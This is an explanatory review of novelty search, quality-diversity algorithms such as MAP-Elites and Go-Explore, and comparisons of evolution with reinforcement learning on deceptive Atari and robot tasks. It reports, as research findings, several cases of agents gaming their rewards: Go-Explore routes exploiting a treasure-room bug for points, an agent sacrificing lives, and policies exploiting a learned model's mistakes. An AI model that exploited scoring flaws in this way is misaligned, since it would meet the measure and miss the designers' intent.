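In the theoretical paper *Novelty search*, Doncieux and colleagues proposed a model of the algorithm and claimed that, in the long run, it behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. Such a search is difficult to achieve because nobody can sample that space directly. An algorithm can pick random weights for a network that steers through a maze, but the endpoints of such networks will not be spread evenly, because many of the networks will spin on the spot or hit the nearest wall.

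The model also helps to explain the open maze. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal takes up a thousandth of the area that robots can reach. Uniform sampling then finds it after about 1,000 trials on average. If removing the walls makes the reachable area 100 times larger, the average rises to about 100,000. The model describes only the long run, but it helps to show why novelty search depends so much on the size of the behaviour space.

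Bowman and Grindrod object that a search with an archive keeps a record of where it has been and should therefore do better than random sampling. Their objection only partly applies, because they describe the claim as one about the space of parameters, while the paper makes it about the space of behaviours.

Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues later found, in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020), that novelty search builds up evolvability, the capacity to produce offspring that behave very differently from their parents. Candidates with this capacity are more likely to have novel offspring, so selection for novelty favours their lineages. They find this pressure even when the space of behaviours is bounded. It would distinguish novelty search from random sampling, because later candidates would be better starting points for further change than early ones.

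### Novelty that leads nowhere

The most practical criticism is that much of the novelty may be useless. Gomes (2013), who applied novelty search to swarms of robots, notes that a significant part of the search can go to behaviours that are new but unfruitful. In 2011, Cuccu and Gomez had already tested novelty search on a task with a much larger space of possible solutions than earlier tests, and found that selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. Novelty was still useful as one part of the score. According to *NOVELEAT*, a student paper that uses the same formula, Cuccu and Gomez used a weighted average of fitness and novelty, which worked best when novelty had a weight between 0.4 and 0.9.

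In reply, Lehman and Stanley concede that novelty search is not a cure-all. They name pattern classification as a poor fit, because nothing in that task limits the possible behaviours the way walls or gravity do. They also acknowledge that novelty search exerts no pressure to refine a solution once it has found one. But they note that other researchers had used it successfully on quite different problems, including finding hidden bugs in software models. When Mouret repeated the maze experiment with another evolutionary algorithm, novelty alone found solutions fastest, and novelty combined with fitness found more exact ones.

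Their own remedy for useless novelty is the minimal criterion, an idea they took from nature, where an organism can live in almost any way as long as it survives long enough to reproduce. In minimal-criteria novelty search, a candidate earns credit for novelty only if it passes some basic test. In the open maze, the test could be that the robot finishes inside the original boundary, so driving off into empty space would earn nothing. Candidates that pass still get no extra credit for being closer to the goal.

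If the criterion is so strict that no candidate in the first generation passes, selection cannot tell the candidates apart, as with a sparse reward. A strict criterion may also discard stepping stones to better candidates, since a robot that leaves the maze might be the first to have learned to steer. One of the methods that Gomes studied tries to avoid this by starting with an easy criterion, based on fitness, and raising it as the population improves, but this reintroduces the fitness function that could be deceptive. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2018) argues that some push towards quality is necessary when the space is boundless or the measure of diversity is unrelated to the behaviour that the designer wants. The next section covers methods that add such a push.

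### Many objectives instead of none

Lehman and Stanley end their 2011 paper with the advice, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, reply that breaking goals into parts may be enough.

Their method splits a trial's total reward into several smaller totals. In a maze, for example, it can add up a robot's progress towards the goal separately for each region. It then chooses parents by lexicase selection, which puts these totals in a random order. It keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first total, then the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate is left. It uses a new random order for each parent.

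Suppose one robot drives straight into a dead end, gaining 6 points in the southern half of the maze and none in the northern half. Another backs away from the goal, losing 2 points in the south, then gains 3 in the north. Their totals are 6 and 1, so selection on the total always picks the first. Lexicase selection picks the second whenever it checks the northern half first, which is half the time. This lets the second robot survive as a stepping stone, although the algorithm never measures novelty.

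Boldi and colleagues tested this on a deceptive maze and on the knight's tour, in which a chess knight must visit all 64 squares exactly once. The puzzle is deceptive because a tour that misses one square may have little in common with a complete one. They compared lexicase selection with MAP-Elites, which stores the best solution found for each kind of behaviour. With 16 or 64 objectives, lexicase selection found longer tours. In the maze, it found the best solution faster, and only the version with a single undivided objective failed to reach the goal.

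These results support the earlier suspicion that Picbreeder and technology are examples of many goals rather than none. They don't show that novelty search is unnecessary, because Boldi and colleagues did not include it in the comparison and ran each method only ten times. Dividing the maze into regions also builds in the assumption that location matters, as Lehman and Stanley did when they chose the final position as the characterisation. But Boldi and colleagues also tried dividing the reward by time, with separate totals for successive parts of the trial. This requires almost no knowledge of the task, and it worked about as well on the deceptive maze. How they divided the reward mattered much more when the aim was to reach as many parts of the maze as possible.

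## Archives of diverse solutions: MAP-Elites and Go-Explore

Novelty search does not improve the stepping stones it finds, and selecting on reward alone discards those that score badly. Quality-diversity algorithms use the reward only to compare candidates that behave alike, so they return a collection of different solutions, each the best found of its kind.

Lehman and Stanley's novelty search with local competition, from 2011, was an early example. It compared each candidate's performance with that of its 15 nearest neighbours in behaviour. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains the idea by noting that a race between bacteria, butterflies, badgers and bears would not help anyone find the fastest of each. The paper's own algorithm, MAP-Elites, replaces the neighbours with a fixed grid. It is simpler and has become the most popular method of this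 kind.

### MAP-Elites on a small grid

The designer chooses a performance measure, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, one of which might hold tall, light robots. The algorithm creates some random candidates, puts each in its cell and keeps the best in each. It then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy the solution stored there.
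2. Mutate the copy and run it to measure its performance and features.
3. Store the newcomer in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the newcomer beats the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

A solution's score affects whether it keeps its cell, but not how often it becomes a parent.

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left of a square arena and the goal is in the bottom right. A wall separates the middle column from the right column, with a gap only in the top row. Each attempt is assigned to a cell based on where the robot finishes, and its score is 10 minus the straight-line distance from there to the goal, measured in cells.

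| | Left | Middle | Right (behind the wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Centre | 7.8 | 8.6 | 9.0 |
| Bottom | 8.0 (start) | 9.0 | 10.0 (goal) |

If each mutation moves the finishing point by at most one cell, an algorithm that keeps only the top scorers will end up with a population of robots stuck at the bottom of the middle column. The route through the gap leads past the top of that column, where a robot scores 7.8, less than one that never moves. MAP-Elites keeps the robot at the top because robots compete only with others that finish in the same cell. Once all six cells on the near side are full, that robot is chosen as the parent one time in six, and eventually one of its offspring gets through the gap.

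The result depends on how the designer divides the space into cells. If the middle column had been a single cell, the robot scoring 9.0 would have replaced the one scoring 7.8, and the search would have been stuck.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on networks that take eight pixels as input and decide whether both halves of the image contain an object. The map's features were a network's connection cost and its modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than a conventional evolutionary algorithm, novelty search with local competition, or random sampling, and it also found the best single network. The conventional algorithm was a weak baseline because the problem was deceptive and the algorithm had no means of preserving diversity. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary.

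Mouret and Clune's analysis of ancestry supports the stepping-stone explanation more directly. Most of the stored networks had parents from nearby cells, but when they traced the full ancestry of four networks, the ancestors came from many regions of the map. Four networks is a very small sample, though they cite a later study that found the same pattern in another domain. That study also found that MAP-Elites produced a better solution for each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

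A map can also spare the designer a decision about the reward. Evolved soft robots had rarely used a stiff, bone-like material that their designers wanted more of. Rewarding bone might have produced robots with too much of it, and nobody knew the right amount. If the amount of bone is a feature of the map, the search looks for the best robot at each amount, and the designer can choose afterwards. *Quality Diversity for Reliable Data Driven Time-Use Optimization* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to time-use planning, and in one version the cells are ranges of the objectives, so the map shows the trade-offs. A map of speed against safety would also keep the balanced policy from the earlier example, which no weighted sum could select.

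### When an archive provably helps

*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) compared MAP-Elites with a standard evolutionary algorithm that selects only by score. Both had the same population size, the same number of random starting solutions and the same mutation, which flips each bit of a solution with probability 1/n. The only difference was that a new solution in MAP-Elites competes with the one already in its cell, while in the standard algorithm it replaces the worst solution in the whole population if it scores better.

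One problem Qian and colleagues study is choosing at most k of n items to maximise a score with diminishing returns. Adding an item never lowers the score, but it adds less when the selection is already large. MAP-Elites sorts solutions into archive cells by the number of items they contain. They prove that it reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, or about 63%, after an expected number of evaluations on the order of n²(log n + k). No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better fraction.

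In the first stage of the proof, the archive acquires the empty selection. Removing one item from the smallest stored selection always produces a newcomer for an empty cell, so the smallest size keeps falling until it reaches zero. The second stage builds back up. Whatever the current selection, some item closes at least 1/k of the gap between its score and the best possible score. After j such additions,

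remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/k)ʲ × best possible score

and after k additions the gap is at most 1/e, or 37%. The archive can't lose ground along the way, because only a better selection of the same size can replace a stored one. If returns diminish only approximately, the guarantee weakens to 1 − e^(−γ), where γ is 1 for exactly diminishing returns and falls towards 0 as the score departs from them.

The rival algorithm can get trapped. Suppose 300 points are split into groups of 110 and 190, and every point in one group is linked to every point in the other. The task is to choose 110 points that touch as many links as possible. Choosing the whole smaller group touches all 20,900 links. Choosing 110 points from the larger group touches only 12,100, or 58%, and swapping one of them for a point in the smaller group reduces this to 12,071. From there, a mutation has to swap more than 30 points at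 once to improve on 12,100. Qian and colleagues prove that on a family of problems like this, the rival's expected time to escape the trap grows exponentially with n.

That result concerns the average time, and the proof relies on an extremely unlikely event. One starting solution has to be in the trap while all the others exceed the size limit, and the algorithm must then copy the trapped solution unchanged until it fills the population. Escaping from there takes so long that even this rare case makes the average exponential.

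A typical run would also fail in the 300-point example, for a simpler reason. Random selections contain about 150 points, over the limit of 110, and every oversized selection scores −1. The rival therefore has no differences in score to select on until a single mutation gets below the limit, which practically never happens at this size. MAP-Elites gets there easily because it keeps smaller selections that fill empty cells, whatever they score. Part of its advantage therefore comes from the flat penalty and would disappear if the penalty grew with the excess.

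The second problem is set cover, where the aim is to find sets of minimum total weight that together contain all m elements. With cells defined by the number of elements covered, MAP-Elites finds a collection with at most (ln m + 1) times the minimum weight in expected polynomial time. On some instances, the rival algorithm takes exponential expected time to get below 2^(m+1)/m times the minimum.

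Both guarantees assume that somebody has chosen suitable cells. In the proofs, MAP-Elites follows the same steps as a greedy algorithm, which adds the most useful item each time, and the cells are defined by the number of steps taken. The greedy algorithm gives the same guarantee much faster. With 300 items, it needs at most 300 evaluations per addition, whereas the bound for MAP-Elites is about 245,000. *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) had already proved the 63% guarantee for a slightly different version of MAP-Elites. It had also shown that this version finds minimum spanning trees efficiently if the cells are defined by the number of connected components in a graph, which also tracks the progress of a greedy algorithm. The theory shows that an archive can preserve stepping stones when the cells separate them, but it gives little help in finding such cells for a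 walking robot.

### Detachment and derailment

Go-Explore archives places within a game instead of whole behaviours. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed it to address two faults they suspected in agents trained on curiosity bonuses.

Detachment means losing track of a promising area. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and explores half of the western one, using up the novelty bonuses as it goes. It then wanders by chance into the eastern maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers bonuses, but the path to it no longer does, and the network has probably forgotten the way. Even if the bonuses grow back, the same thing may happen again.

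Derailment means that an agent fails to get back to a promising place because of the random actions it needs to explore. Suppose reaching a ledge takes 100 correct actions, the agent acts at random 5% of the time, and every random action is fatal. The agent reaches the ledge in 0.6% of attempts. Cutting the randomness to 1% raises this to 37%, but the agent explores only a fifth as much once it arrives.

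### Go first, then explore

Go-Explore keeps an archive of cells, each standing for a group of similar game states. In the simplest version, a cell is the game screen shrunk to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey. Each cell stores a saved copy of the game and the sequence of actions that led there. The exploration phase repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell, favouring those that exploration has seldom visited. In most of the later experiments, the probability was proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of visits. It never reaches zero, so the algorithm never abandons a cell completely.
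2. Return to it by loading the saved game.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, each of which repeats the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored route.

The fourth step resembles MAP-Elites, except that Go-Explore continues from where an earlier route stopped, while MAP-Elites alters a policy and runs it again from the start. Go-Explore's exploration phase doesn't train a network.

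The first phase produces a fixed list of actions, which fails as soon as the game varies. A second phase, called robustification, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that copes with variation. The agent begins near the end of a stored route and practises until it scores at least as well as the route did. The starting point then moves back a little, and the process repeats until the agent starts from the beginning of the game. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, this succeeded in 40% of attempts when the agent learned from one route, and in all five attempts when it learned from ten.

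### Scores on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall

In *First return, then explore* (2021), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues tested an improved version of Go-Explore. In the variants with domain knowledge, the cells recorded the character's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also the level and the keys held. During testing, the game replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with a repeat of the previous action.

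| Average score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result under these conditions | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, domain knowledge, no resets | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |

The maximum score on Pitfall is 112,000, and the human record on Montezuma's Revenge was 1.2 million. Under easier conditions, Agent57 scored 18,756 on Pitfall and 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge. It did better on Pitfall than Go-Explore with shrunken screens, but this version of Go-Explore scored higher than Agent57 on seven of the 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues tested.

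Domain knowledge mattered so much because it determined which states Go-Explore treated as different. When the 2019 version used shrunken screens instead, it found about 22 of Pitfall's 255 rooms and no rewards. Ecoffet and colleagues thought this was because many places in the game look almost identical but require different actions. The 2021 version adjusted the shrinking automatically as it explored, and it did find rewards.

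An archive doesn't protect against a faulty score. Go-Explore keeps the higher-scoring route to each cell, even when the score comes from exploiting a bug. In 2019, its exploration phase completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge in 57 of the 100 runs with shrunken screens. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug that keeps the player in the treasure room, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the final policies.

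### What depends on resetting the simulator

Loading a saved game cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold compared with replaying the actions. It also removed derailment, because loading always restores the saved state. Most competing algorithms had to cope with random variation throughout training, so researchers disagreed about whether the comparison was fair. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that most robots learn in simulators and that the reliability of the final policy is what matters.

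Resets can also mislead the search. Suppose a robot has to cross a busy road and there is a bridge some way off. If every attempt starts from the same saved state, the traffic is the same each time, so a lucky dash between the cars will eventually succeed. The dash is shorter, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. No policy can repeat it reliably in different traffic, so robustification fails.

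For tasks without such traps, resets can be very effective. Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and was rewarded only for success. For each shelf, Go-Explore found solutions within 20 million frames of exploration, and 198 of 200 robustification runs succeeded. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with a visit-count bonus, using the same cells, found no reward in 2 billion frames. In 18 of the 20 runs they analysed, it had grasped the object less than a tenth as often as it had touched it, even though rarer events earned larger bonuses. This is good evidence of derailment, but the comparison agent couldn't reset the simulator, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the archive from that of the resets.

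The version without resets separates them better. It trains a policy to reach a chosen cell by following the stored route, with a small reward for reaching each cell along the way. If the agent takes too long to reach the next cell, its actions become more random until it gets there, so it explores mostly where it is stuck. Once it reaches the chosen cell, it explores either by taking random actions or by using the policy to aim for new cells. The agent discovered about four times as many cells when it used the policy, presumably because a policy that has learned to jump a gap can use the skill elsewhere.

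This version beat the earlier algorithms on both games, so the archive is useful even without resets. Its score on Montezuma's Revenge was about an eighteenth of the score with resets, but the training also differed in other ways, and the scores were still rising when it ended. Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version only with domain knowledge, so its performance with shrunken screens is unknown.

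Losing a life carried no penalty in Montezuma's Revenge, so the agent also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. As a result, it often reached the treasure room on its last life, when a bug in the Atari software kept it from advancing to the next level. The researchers ended each training episode at the first death, which avoided the bug and discouraged dying.

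### Policy gradients in place of blind mutation

MAP-Elites changes weights at random, which is inefficient for a network with thousands of them. PGA-MAP-Elites therefore improves some of the offspring with policy gradients. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the return from each action, and adjusts the offspring's weights to favour actions with high predicted returns. Offspring still survive only if they qualify for a place in the archive.

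Lim, Flageat and Cully (2022), in *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients*, added a learned model of the environment. Their algorithm, GDA-QD, tries mutations inside the model and passes on the promising ones, improving a tenth of them with gradients. It then runs every candidate in the real environment before storing it. A policy that exploits the model's mistakes, as in the Doom experiment, can therefore use up an evaluation, but its inflated score in the model can't get it into the archive.

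They compared methods on three deceptive tasks. In two, a point or a four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze, and in the third, the robot had to run forwards past a trap. The table gives the median, over 15 runs, of the best total reward, and higher is better.

| Method | Point in a maze | Robot and trap | Robot in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (reinforcement learning) | −126.2 | 204.7 | 1.06 |
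| Evolution strategy on the reward | −126.9 | 201.0 | 0.97 |
| Evolution strategy on novelty | −147.8 | −13.1 | 1.23 |
| MAP-Elites | −25.4 | 218.8 | 1.29 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | −24.1 | 274.5 | 1.48 |
| GDA-QD | −24.2 | 342.2 | 1.87 |

In the point maze, reinforcement learning and the evolution strategy finished with almost the same reward, which suggests that both got stuck in the same dead end. MAP-Elites, also an evolutionary method and using the same reward, escaped it. SMERL, a reinforcement learning method that optimises for varied behaviour as well as reward, scored −38.3. Diversity therefore seems to have mattered more than the choice between evolution and reinforcement learning. Gradients added little in this maze but helped considerably with the robot.

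The evolution strategies were at a disadvantage because Lim and colleagues counted every altered copy of the network as an evaluation, and each update needs a great many copies. The archives also described behaviour by final position, which suits a maze, and SAC was given no equivalent information.

Another way to combine novelty and reward is to alternate between them. In *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, Paolo (2022) uses novelty search until it finds a reward, then alternates between novelty search and local searches that maximise the reward from that point.

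### Robots that moved without their feet

The features of a map are also a specification, and they can produce surprising results. Researchers who want a robot with many gaits often describe each gait by the proportion of time that each foot touches the ground. A value of zero for every foot seems impossible for a walking robot, so that cell should stay empty.

PPGA (Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence), another hybrid of quality diversity and policy gradients, filled that corner of the map for a simulated humanoid. Trials normally end when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, to save time after a fall. Dharna and colleagues recount that the researchers removed this rule to see what PPGA would find. The humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and both feet off the ground almost all the time. MAP-Elites had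 earlier found a similar solution for a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

Empty cells make such finds more likely, because the first candidate to reach one is stored whatever its score. The measure was correct for both robots, since their feet really were off the ground. The researchers had assumed that a robot moves by stepping, but neither the reward nor the features required it to. Sliding on its hips might be useful for a robot with damaged feet, and because the archive also stores the ordinary gaits, a designer who doesn't want the slide can ignore it. An optimiser that returns a single policy would return only the slide if it scored best.

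## Reinforcement learning and evolution compared on the same tasks

Researchers have rarely run reinforcement learning and evolution on the same task under the same conditions. In the closest comparisons, which date from 2017 to 2022, neither was better overall. In these experiments, replacing reward with novelty often affected results more than replacing the optimiser, and it helped mainly when the reward was deceptive. By late 2026, many of the best results on hard-exploration tasks came from tree search and pretrained language models.

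### Thirteen Atari games

Such and colleagues compared their simple genetic algorithm with an evolution strategy and two reinforcement learning methods, DQN (the deep version of Q-learning) and A3C (a policy-gradient method that plays many copies of a game in parallel). All four optimised for the game score. As a control, they also ran a random search, generating networks at random and keeping the best.

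| Game | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategy | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training frames | 200 million | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Amidar | 978 | 264 | 112 | 263 | 143 |
| Assault | 4,280 | 5,475 | 1,674 | 714 | 649 |
| Asterix | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 | 1,850 | 1,197 |
| Asteroids | 1,365 | 4,475 | 1,562 | 1,661 | 1,307 |
| Atlantis | 279,987 | 911,091 | 1,267,410 | 76,273 | 26,371 |
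| Enduro | 729 | −82 | 95 | 60 | 36 |
| Frostbite | 797 | 191 | 370 | 4,536 | 1,164 |
| Gravitar | 473 | 304 | 805 | 476 | 431 |
| Kangaroo | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 | 3,790 | 1,099 |
| Seaquest | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 | 798 | 503 |
| Skiing | −13,062 | −10,911 | −15,443 | −6,502 | −7,679 |
| Venture | 163 | 23 | 760 | 969 | 488 |
| Zaxxon | 5,363 | 24,622 | 6,380 | 6,180 | 2,538 |

A3C scored highest on four games, and each of the other three methods scored highest on three. In pairwise comparisons, the genetic algorithm beat each of the other methods on six of the 13 games, though one of its wins over DQN was by 476 to 473. With six billion frames, it improved on every game and beat DQN and A3C on seven games each and the evolution strategy on eight.

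The most surprising result is that random search beat A3C on six games, and DQN and the evolution strategy on three each. In Frostbite, the player has to jump between moving rows of ice to build an igloo, then enter it for a large reward. One randomly generated network did this and scored 3,620. Its median score was 3,170 over 200 games with slightly different starts, so it was not just repeating a lucky sequence of moves. A low score from a reinforcement learning agent is therefore weak evidence that a game is hard to explore.

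Such and colleagues suggest that evolution explores more consistently because an altered network keeps the same tendencies, such as always moving up, for a whole episode. But this is also true of the evolution strategy, which did worse than random search on Frostbite. The evolution strategy also had the worst score of all on Skiing, even though the game's long-delayed penalty ought to favour methods that learn only from an episode's total reward.

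The comparison was uneven in several ways. DQN trained on a fifth as many frames as the genetic algorithm but used about five times as many passes through its network. It took 7 to 10 days, while the genetic algorithm took about four hours on one powerful desktop. The A3C scores came from a different test that started games from positions taken from human play. Such and colleagues had also tuned the genetic algorithm on six of the 13 games. They compared it with the original DQN rather than later versions such as Rainbow because their genetic algorithm was also basic. The results show that simple evolution could compete with the reinforcement learning of 2015 and 2016, but not that the two families are equally good.

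### The Image Hard Maze

Such and colleagues changed both the signal and the optimiser in their Image Hard Maze. This version of Lehman and Stanley's hard maze has the same reward, which draws robots into dead ends, but the network sees the maze from above as an 84 by 84 pixel image.

| Optimiser | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Closeness to the goal | Stuck in the second trap |
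| Genetic algorithm | Novelty of the final position | Reached the goal |
| Evolution strategy | Closeness to the goal | Stuck near the first trap in 8 of 10 runs, in the second trap in the others |
| DQN | Progress towards the goal at each step | Stuck in the second trap |
| A2C (a close relative of A3C) | Progress towards the goal at each step | Stuck elsewhere in the maze |

The two genetic algorithms differed only in their signal, so one succeeded because of its signal. Keeping the reward but switching the optimiser to DQN or A2C didn't help, even though both received feedback at every step.

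In eight runs, the evolution strategy could not reliably get through a narrow corridor that genetic algorithms have always passed. Such and colleagues attribute this to the way the strategy averages scores: if most altered copies crash into the corridor's walls, it moves away even though a few get through.

The experiment did not include a reinforcement learner with a curiosity bonus. Such and colleagues acknowledge that one might have done as well as novelty search, so the maze result supports rewarding exploration but can't show that evolution is the better way to do it.

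### A humanoid with and without a trap

Conti and colleagues kept the evolution strategy but varied the signal it optimized. In the first task, a simulated humanoid with 17 joint motors had to learn to walk in any direction. The reward depended on staying upright, distance, energy use and the force of impacts, while novelty depended only on where the robot finished. In the second, the reward was distance travelled forwards, and a three-sided enclosure stood a short way in front of the robot.

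| Signal | Ordinary walking | Walking with the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 8,099 | 5.3 |
| Novelty only | 6,011 | 16.5 |
| Equal mix of reward and novelty | 6,757 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive mix | 7,923 | 37.1 |

These are medians over ten runs, and the two columns use different reward scales. On ordinary ground, reward alone did better than novelty alone, although novelty consistently produced robots that could walk. With the trap, novelty alone did better, and reward alone led the robot into the enclosure in every run.

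The adaptive version multiplies each altered copy's noise by

wF + (1 − w)N

where F is its reward and N its novelty, both converted to ranks. The weight w starts at 1, so the search begins by following reward alone. If 50 generations pass without a new best reward, w falls by 0.05, and each new best raises it by 0.05 again. The adaptive version walked into the trap at first, then got out as the weight on novelty grew. On ordinary ground, its result did not differ significantly from that of reward alone.

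The three versions with novelty each maintained five separate networks, while the reward-only version had one, so the versions differed in more than the signal they followed. Having five networks was probably not enough on its own to avoid the trap, since the adaptive version also had five and still entered it while following reward. Conti and colleagues left separating the effects of novelty and multiple networks to future work.

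The choice of evolutionary method also mattered on this robot. With the standard reward for walking forwards, Such and colleagues' genetic algorithm took about 15 times as much computation as an evolution strategy to reach a slightly worse result. The methods differed this much even though both used the total reward, so a result for one evolutionary algorithm is weak evidence about evolution in general.

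### Novelty on Atari

Conti and colleagues then tested the four signals on 12 Atari games. They described behaviour by the contents of the console's memory at every step. The table shows six of the games. Its last column gives the best result among three reinforcement learning agents: DQN, a version of DQN that adds noise to its weights, and A3C with a pseudo-count bonus.

| Game | Reward | Novelty | Equal mix | Adaptive mix | Best reinforcement learner |
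|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 367 | 250 | 2,979 | 3,785 | 1,000 |
| Seaquest | 960 | 1,045 | 2,330 | 960 | 4,163 |
| Q*bert | 1,075 | 1,234 | 1,400 | 1,350 | 15,805 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,498 | 2,252 | 3,495 | 5,171 | 2,722 |
| Zaxxon | 9,885 | 1,762 | 6,723 | 7,303 | 7,956 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 143 |

The adaptive mix had the highest score on five of the 12 games, the reinforcement learners on six between them, and the evolution strategy that used reward alone on one. Conti and colleagues write that one of the two exploring reinforcement learners beat every evolution strategy on only three games and the other on only two, but by their own scores each did so on five.

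Seaquest is a clear case of deception because the submarine has to surface for air, which means giving up points for a while. The reward-only strategy learned to stay at the bottom and shoot fish until its air ran out. Novelty alone learned to surface in all five runs, and the equal mix also learned to shoot well. The adaptive mix failed because it adapted too slowly. In 200 generations, its weight on reward, w, could fall at most four times, from 1 to 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let w change every 10 generations instead of every 50, the adaptive mix did as well as the equal mix.

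Frostbite is harder to interpret. Adding novelty raised the evolution strategy's score tenfold, but the plain genetic algorithm had already reached 4,536 using only the game score, so changing the optimiser was at least as effective. Novelty did not help on Montezuma's Revenge, where many changes in the console's memory have nothing to do with reaching a new room.

### Collections of skills

*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that produce many policies instead of one. Having several policies helps if a robot breaks a leg, because one of its other gaits may still work.

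Each of the four reinforcement learning methods trains one network that receives a skill label as an extra input. In one pair, based on DIAYN, a second network is trained to infer the label from the states the robot visits, and the agent receives a bonus when the inference is right. As a result, different labels produce different behaviour. The other pair, based on DADS, rewards skills whose effects are distinct and predictable. All four also use the task's reward. The quality-diversity methods are MAP-Elites, PGA-MAP-Elites, and a version of each that learns its own description of behaviour.

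Every method had two hours on the same type of graphics processor, with five runs in each of seven environments. Chalumeau and colleagues measured the fitness of the best single policy and the "QD score", which adds up the fitness of the best policy in every filled cell of an archive. The table shows the best result from the four reinforcement learning methods and the best from the four evolutionary methods.

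| Environment | Best policy: reinforcement learning | Best policy: quality diversity | QD score (thousands): reinforcement learning | QD score (thousands): quality diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot and trap | 1,280 | 977 | 242 | 789 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −7,620 | −9,270 | 918 | 2,980 |
| Point in a maze | −40 | −23 | 389 | 458 |
| Four-legged robot running forwards | 1,710 | 1,450 | 288 | 919 |
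| Four-legged robot, any direction | 249 | 249 | 305 | 400 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,190 | 1,220 | 492 | 823 |
| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner) | 2,130 | 1,750 | 1,680 | 3,050 |

Reinforcement learning found the better single policy in four environments and quality diversity in two. Quality diversity had the higher QD score in all seven, but that score is close to the quantity its algorithms are built to maximise, and MAP-Elites used the same description of behaviour as the score. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge this bias and tried to reduce it by storing the reinforcement learners' intermediate policies in an archive too, and by setting those learners to vary the robot's position in the environments where the score depended on position.

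The tests on altered robots are fairer. After training, the researchers changed gravity or weakened a leg, tried every skill in each collection, and kept the one that worked best. For changes of less than 50%, the quality-diversity methods that use policy gradients did about as well as reinforcement learning, and the two without gradients did worse. For the most extreme changes, a quality-diversity method came first in 10 of 12 cases. Part of that advantage may come from having more policies to try. Each skill had 100 trials, so testing a full archive of 1,024 policies would take about 100,000 trials, which is a lot for a damaged robot.

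In a final test, a controller trained by reinforcement learning chose a new skill every ten steps to get the half-cheetah over a row of hurdles. It succeeded with the skills from only two of the eight methods, PGA-MAP-Elites from the evolutionary side and DIAYN with the task reward from the reinforcement learning side, and did about equally well with each.

### What makes the comparisons unfair

Novelty search and quality diversity often depend on a description of behaviour that somebody chose for the task, which an ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't get. In *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, Jackson and Daley (2019) tried to do without one by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of button presses into another. On four Atari games, selecting for this kind of novelty produced distinctive play but lower scores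 than the plain genetic algorithm. Using it only to restart a stalled search beat the plain algorithm on two of the four. Both versions failed on Montezuma's Revenge in preliminary tests. Descriptions can also be learned, but Paolo's first method for learning them from images still needed someone to specify when in a trial to take the image. *TopoExplore* (2026) still uses a hand-made description, reading the level, room, keys and position in Montezuma's Revenge from the game's memory.

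Resetting a game to a saved state makes exploration easier, as it did for Go-Explore. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* reports that starting episodes from points along a human demonstration largely bypasses the exploration problem. Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search can both use resets, so this advantage isn't specific to either.

The ranking can change depending on whether the methods are limited by time or by interactions with the environment. Chalumeau and colleagues note that quality diversity sometimes needs a hundred times as many interactions as reinforcement learning. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, where thousands of trials can run at once, so their two-hour limit suited evolution. On a physical robot, where every trial takes real time, a limit on interactions would be more relevant and would favour reinforcement learning.

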